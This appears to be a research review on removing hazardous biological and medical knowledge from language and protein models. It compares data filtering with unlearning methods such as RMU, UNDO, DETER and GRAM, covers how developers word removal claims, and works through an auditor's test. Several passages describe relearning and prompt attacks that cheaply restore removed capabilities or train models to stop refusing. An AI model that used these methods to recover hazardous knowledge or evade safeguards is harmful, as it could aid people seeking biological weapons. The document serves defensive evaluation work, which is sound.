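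Newer removal methods do better than older ones. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model treated with its method took 820 training steps to regain 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for an older method. The test used at most 50 training examples, far fewer than the roughly 80,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. It didn't include a filtered model, so it's unclear whether a model that never saw the data would need about 820 steps to reach the same performance or many more.

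Imitation can be made more robust by damaging the model first. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, starts from a model whose unwanted capability has already been suppressed and mixes its weights with random noise:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with both at 1, the model starts again from random weights. UNDO then trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as slow to relearn as retrained ones, using 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining, which would still be an enormous amount for a leading model. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

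### How filtering works in larger models

The medical filters that Rathi and Radford tested had more effect in larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger unfiltered models learn more medicine than smaller ones, and filtering reduces that gain.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations on viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, in models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, filtered models gained 99% as much as unfiltered ones. Most of the damage to the largest filtered model's predictions of viral sequences was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best, so filtering evidently removes only what a model would otherwise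 have learned.

Filtering might still fail for larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, since the researchers stopped training at about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, while other open models they tested scored between 61% and 72%. A blocklist that misses 2% of hazardous documents may be good enough for such a model but inadequate for a current one.

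Filtering and unlearning also differ more in larger models. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed a thirteenth as many tokens as one trained with individual medical tokens removed, but about two-thirds as many as one trained with whole documents removed. RMU had made the model much worse at predicting medical text than any filter had, but most of that damage disappeared almost as soon as further training began.

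Filtering itself can be reversed with modest resources. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models on the excluded viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered models. The most expensive recovery, for a model with three billion weights, took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $80 of computing. When later trained on other tasks, a recovered model performed almost exactly as well as an unfiltered one.

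They also estimate that the computing for one full relearning run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The training text may be harder to obtain than the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public.

The two groups disagree about whether scale helps the defender. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, because the gap they had to close grew faster than their ability to learn. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on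 more tokens.

### Suppression during training

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of the removed material, but it doesn't make the model slow to learn that material later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to achieve both effects. They removed the documents with the most medical content from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of biomedical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

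| Weights | Filtering alone | Removing medical tokens | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. It barely affected the model's ability to predict general text, but did some extra damage to its performance on biology, the closest subject the model was meant to keep.

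The filter had removed about four billion tokens from the largest model's training data, and 100,000 tokens of further training, about the length of a novel, can't have taught the model everything that was removed. The model probably learned the style and vocabulary of biomedical papers, which would be enough to improve its average predictions. This may also be why filtering seems so much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured recovery by the model's answers to specific questions. On medical exam questions, which Glarou and Jaggi also tested, DETER kept an advantage over filtering alone throughout a longer attack, but by the end it was no better than removing medical tokens.

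Glarou and Jaggi's experiments also show that a bad initial score doesn't mean a model will be hard to retrain. They normally kept separate records of the optimizer's recent updates for ordinary training and suppression. With one shared record in a 113-million-weight model, suppression raised the error on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 with separate records. But the model with the shared record was no harder to retrain on medicine, because nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps.

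The evidence for DETER comes from one research group and one subject, with a single training seed per model. The group also used a lower suppression strength at the largest size, so the trend across sizes may not be due to size alone. But a twentyfold difference is much larger than the seed effects that other studies have found in ordinary test scores, and DETER did better at all four sizes.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

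An attacker can put hazardous text in the prompt instead of training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's biology sample. Models answered each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against either this attack or further training, but no model resisted the two together.

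How much this matters depends on what the user already has. *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. But the test only required the model to find an answer in a single abstract. A capable model that can search the web might combine many papers and help a novice apply them, which is much closer to what people fear. The developer of a hosted model can at least monitor for this, and Rathi and Radford argue that filtering makes monitoring easier, because a model that doesn't know the subject has to work through it at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more to detect.

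### Whether safety requires a match

A model can match one that never saw the hazardous data and still be unsafe. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that if only the outputs match, a little training can bring the capability back. If the weights match too, the model has the same weaknesses as a filtered one. It can use dangerous text in a prompt, and someone with the right data can train the capability into it for the price of a restaurant meal. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* reports tests of another group's models, in which the one trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered one. Examples in the prompt also led it to comply more easily than the unfiltered model.

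A match isn't necessary either. DETER's models were trained on the medical documents to get worse at predicting them, so they don't fit the description "never saw the data". They are also measurably harder to teach than filtered models, so a strict equivalence test would reject them. A filtered model with circuit breaking would fail the same test because it can't use an answer given in its own prompt, as ordinary models can. Both kinds of model are probably safer than models that were only filtered.

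One can reasonably argue for keeping the filtered model as a minimum standard. An unlearned model that relearns much faster than a filtered one almost certainly still contains some of what the developer meant to remove, and most methods applied after training fail in this way. For an open model, that failure defeats the purpose of removal. For a hosted model that users can't train, relearning speed matters less than whether they can extract the knowledge with prompts, so a developer could accept a model that fails the relearning test but resists extraction.

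## Wording a claim of removal that the evidence supports

"We removed the hazardous knowledge" could describe a model that is safe only to host or one whose weights are safe to release, and readers can't tell from it which tests the developer ran. A developer can make at least four more specific claims, and only one of them always requires models that never saw the data.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Comparison model |
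|---|---|---|
| The developer did not train the model on these data | A verifiable record of training from the first step, and an inspection of the files | None |
| The model is indistinguishable from retrained models within a stated tolerance | A declared forget set, training procedure and distance, and several retrained models | Models that never saw the data |
| The model's hazard score is below a threshold | A test, and a stated effort to get the model's best performance | None |
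| Restoring the knowledge takes at least a stated amount of training | A definition of "restored", suitable training text, and a search for cheap attacks | Often a model that did see the data |

The claim that a model was never trained on the hazardous data is true of a filtered model, even if that model has inferred a dangerous fact from permitted text. It is false of an unlearned model because the original training run used the forget set. A claim about the hazard score covers test results rather than training data, so a model could meet it because it lacks the knowledge, because the knowledge has been successfully suppressed, or because it does poorly on tests in general.

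Testing can establish an upper limit on the training needed to restore the knowledge, but it can't prove a minimum. If a tester succeeds in 5,000 steps, a better attack might need only 500.

Maiwald and colleagues word their results with this in mind. They scored their protein models only at intervals during further training, so they give the cost of recovery for the largest one as a range of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79. They also acknowledge that cheaper attacks may exist, such as editing the weights directly. Their claim depends on a comparison model because they define recovery as matching an unfiltered model, but a fixed target score would remove that dependence.

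### Whether retraining should remain the standard

Yoon and colleagues would use the word "unlearning" only when the goal is to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give other goals other names, such as "suppression" for making certain outputs less likely and "obfuscation" for scrambling a model's internal activity on a subject.

In their clearest example, a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and later has to remove the solutions' influence. A model that refuses to answer those problems would pass many unlearning tests while still solving similar problems better than it would have without the training. Comparing it with a model retrained without the solutions would expose this, even if nobody had thought to set a limit on mathematical ability.

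The same standard can work against safety, because it requires an unlearned model to still answer any dangerous question that retrained models can. Yoon and colleagues don't object to suppressing such answers, but they want developers to call that something other than unlearning and test it against a separate standard.

They accept that retraining a leading model is often impractical. A developer could instead use the last checkpoint from before the forget set entered training, or retrain at a smaller scale, and state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier determined what counts as evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the same word for the wider goal of removing a whole concept, so until researchers agree, readers can't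 tell from the word alone what a developer is promising.

Others would drop the retrained model as the target when the aim is safety. Alkhatib and colleagues argue in the title of their paper that the field should focus on risk-aware output control. The best argument for this is that a limit on the released model's abilities still applies when retrained models would themselves be dangerous, and it can be checked without retraining.

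However, someone has to choose the limit. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. A numerical threshold doesn't settle such questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures with an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. With so few experts, one or two people's scores largely determine that figure, and the median would have been just as defensible. The retraining standard has the same problem, because choosing a forget set is also a policy choice.

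### How much the result depends on the testers

A threshold or cost claim also depends on how hard the testers tried. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes relearning attacks that used biology text from WMDP against several well-known unlearning methods. None of the methods prevented the attack once the testers had tried enough learning rates, although rates above 3 × 10⁻⁵ made training unstable.

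Tests can also make removal look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the other authors, even though the model was released before they were invented. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

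Feng and colleagues suspect that prompts can also teach a model. In one published attack, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. They estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the answers to 55% of the questions. But the attackers tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have contained the answers to the rest. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge that remained after unlearning.

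Whether this problem matters depends on the claim. A claim of removal requires running the same attack on models retrained without the hazardous data, to account for what the attack itself teaches. For a claim about the resources an attack requires, the source of the knowledge doesn't matter, but the higher score must reflect real ability rather than better exam technique. Comparison models can therefore be a useful control even when the developer doesn't mention them in the claim.

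### How developers have worded their claims

Most published statements about filtering describe a process. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4 using "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. The model summaries on its Transparency Hub, dated October 2 (Anthropic, 2026), use almost the same words for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic treats all three as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it relies on separate safeguards to block such requests, so it would be a mistake to read its sentence about filtering as a claim of removal.

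OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* uses similar wording, referring to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" and mitigate risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as High in biological and chemical capability. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, an outside tester, also describes the flagship as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

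The card for the gpt-oss models is more specific, stating that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. This still describes the data, and OpenAI's own research gives little reason to infer that the model lacks this knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. They therefore expected gpt-oss-120b to do worse at biology than o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction in its training data, yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well.

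The comparison was loose because the two models differ in other ways, and it tested the halving of the biology data more directly than it tested the GPT-4o filters. Still, outsiders rarely get even this much information. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

Developers of biological models have described their exclusions by category. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, an open model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), while ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The developers of ESM3-open also showed that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's hazardous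 abilities by training it on the excluded genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the filtering's effect this training reversed.

An accurate claim about scores can still mislead. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering at Anthropic reduced accuracy on WMDP questions by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance". The raw score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. A reader who saw only the 33% might think the raw score fell much further. Chen and colleagues report the raw scores alongside the 33%, with a margin of 0.4 points, but don't explain whether that margin covers differences between training runs. They leave the question of how much of the effect further training could reverse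 to later work.

OpenAI made a much stronger kind of claim about gpt-oss-120b when it said that the model did not reach the High category even after adversarial training. A model in that category could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web and to solve biology problems. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that outside reviewers made about the work.

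That claim doesn't need a model that never saw the data, and readers can use the published description of the attacker to judge how much effort went into the attacks. The claim is weaker for attacks the team didn't try. For biology, the team relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and only inferred from the o4-mini comparison that more pretraining on biology text might not bring quick gains.

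Anthropic has also made a direct comparison with models that never saw the data, but only for experimental models. Its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small removable module to each layer for each sensitive subject. According to the post, deleting a module removed the capability "about as effectively as never having trained on that data at all".

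The supporting evidence comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which measures each model by how much of an ordinary model's training would produce the same prediction error. In a small experiment with children's stories, repeated with three seeds, a filtered model did as well on one excluded topic as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training. GRAM with that topic's module deleted did as well as the ordinary model did after 61%.

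But GRAM models do train on the sensitive data. In the experiment with virology and other realistic subjects, the permanent part of the model learned from about half of the sensitive batches, chosen at random. "We didn't train this part of the model on virology" would be false, even though the comparison with filtered models may hold. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of further training, and they expect more training to restore some of the capability. Anthropic adds that the tests measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and that it hasn't used GRAM in any production model.

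Readers can mistake even a clear number for a measure of how hard an attack is. Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 7,000 times for their medical filter, but that figure describes ordinary training. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge.

### A statement that an auditor could sign

Suppose a developer has used an unlearning method on a model with seven billion weights and wants to release it. An auditor asks the developer to declare the following choices before any testing.

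| Choice | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Forget set | Every document that version 2 of the developer's pathogen filter flags, or 4% of the training data |
| Replacement text | Other biology documents, keeping the number of training steps the same |
| Comparison models | Six, trained from scratch with the original code and order of stages but new seeds |
| Hazard score | Accuracy on the 868 WMDP biology questions that are harder to guess |
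| Tolerance | 3 points above or below the average of the comparison models |
| Attacks | 12, from four learning rates and three sets of training text |
| Recovery | A score of 43%, which the original model had before unlearning |

If each run takes 15,600 GPU-hours, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the six comparison models take 93,600 GPU-hours. That costs about $374,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100 chip.

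The comparison models score 33.1%, 34.0%, 34.6%, 35.2%, 36.0% and 37.1%. The average is 35.0% and the standard deviation is 1.43 points. The unlearned model scores 36.4%, which is 1.4 points above the average. Six runs give only an estimate of the average that the procedure would produce over many runs, so the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference:

1.4 ± 2.015 × 1.43 / √6, or 0.2 to 2.6 points.

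The whole interval lies within the 3-point tolerance. The unlearned model's score is also well inside 31.0% to 39.0%, the range in which a seventh comparison model would probably score.

The auditor then runs all 12 attacks on each model, checks the score every 100 steps, and records the fastest recovery. The comparison models take 5,200, 6,000, 6,800, 7,400, 8,500 and 9,900 steps to recover. Using logarithms as before, the auditor expects a seventh such model to take between about 3,700 and 13,600. The unlearned model recovers between steps 1,500 and 1,600.

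The auditor could sign this:

> On 868 biology questions, the released model scored 36.4%, which is 0.2 to 2.6 points above the average for models trained without the documents that filter version 2 flags (90% confidence interval, six runs). The fastest of 12 attacks restored the original score of 43% within 1,600 steps, while the six comparison models needed 5,200 to 9,900 steps.

The same data would not support this:

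> The model has unlearned the hazardous data and is indistinguishable from one that never saw them.

The relearning results contradict the claim that the model is indistinguishable. The phrase "the hazardous data" also doesn't specify the filter version, so a reader can't tell which documents the comparison models were not trained on. If the unlearned model had taken 6,000 steps to recover, the auditor could have added that these tests did not distinguish it from the comparison models, though that would not have shown that it was equivalent to them in every respect.

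The auditor also could not sign a statement that recovery takes at least 1,500 steps, because a thirteenth attack might be faster. Claiming that the method generally matches retraining would go too far as well, because the developer applied it to only one original model. None of the six comparison models scored above 40%, but at the 95% confidence level, as many as 39% of all models trained the same way could score above 40%.

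A developer who couldn't afford the six comparison models could still publish the released model's score and the results of the attacks. The developer should then report both the number of steps in the fastest attack and its cost in dollars. If each step uses 30,000 tokens, 1,600 steps use 48 million. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the attack takes about two exaFLOPs. At Maiwald and colleagues' assumed price and efficiency, that is less than two hours on one H100, or about $7. Someone deciding whether to release the weights would learn more from that figure than from the 1.4-point difference in scores.
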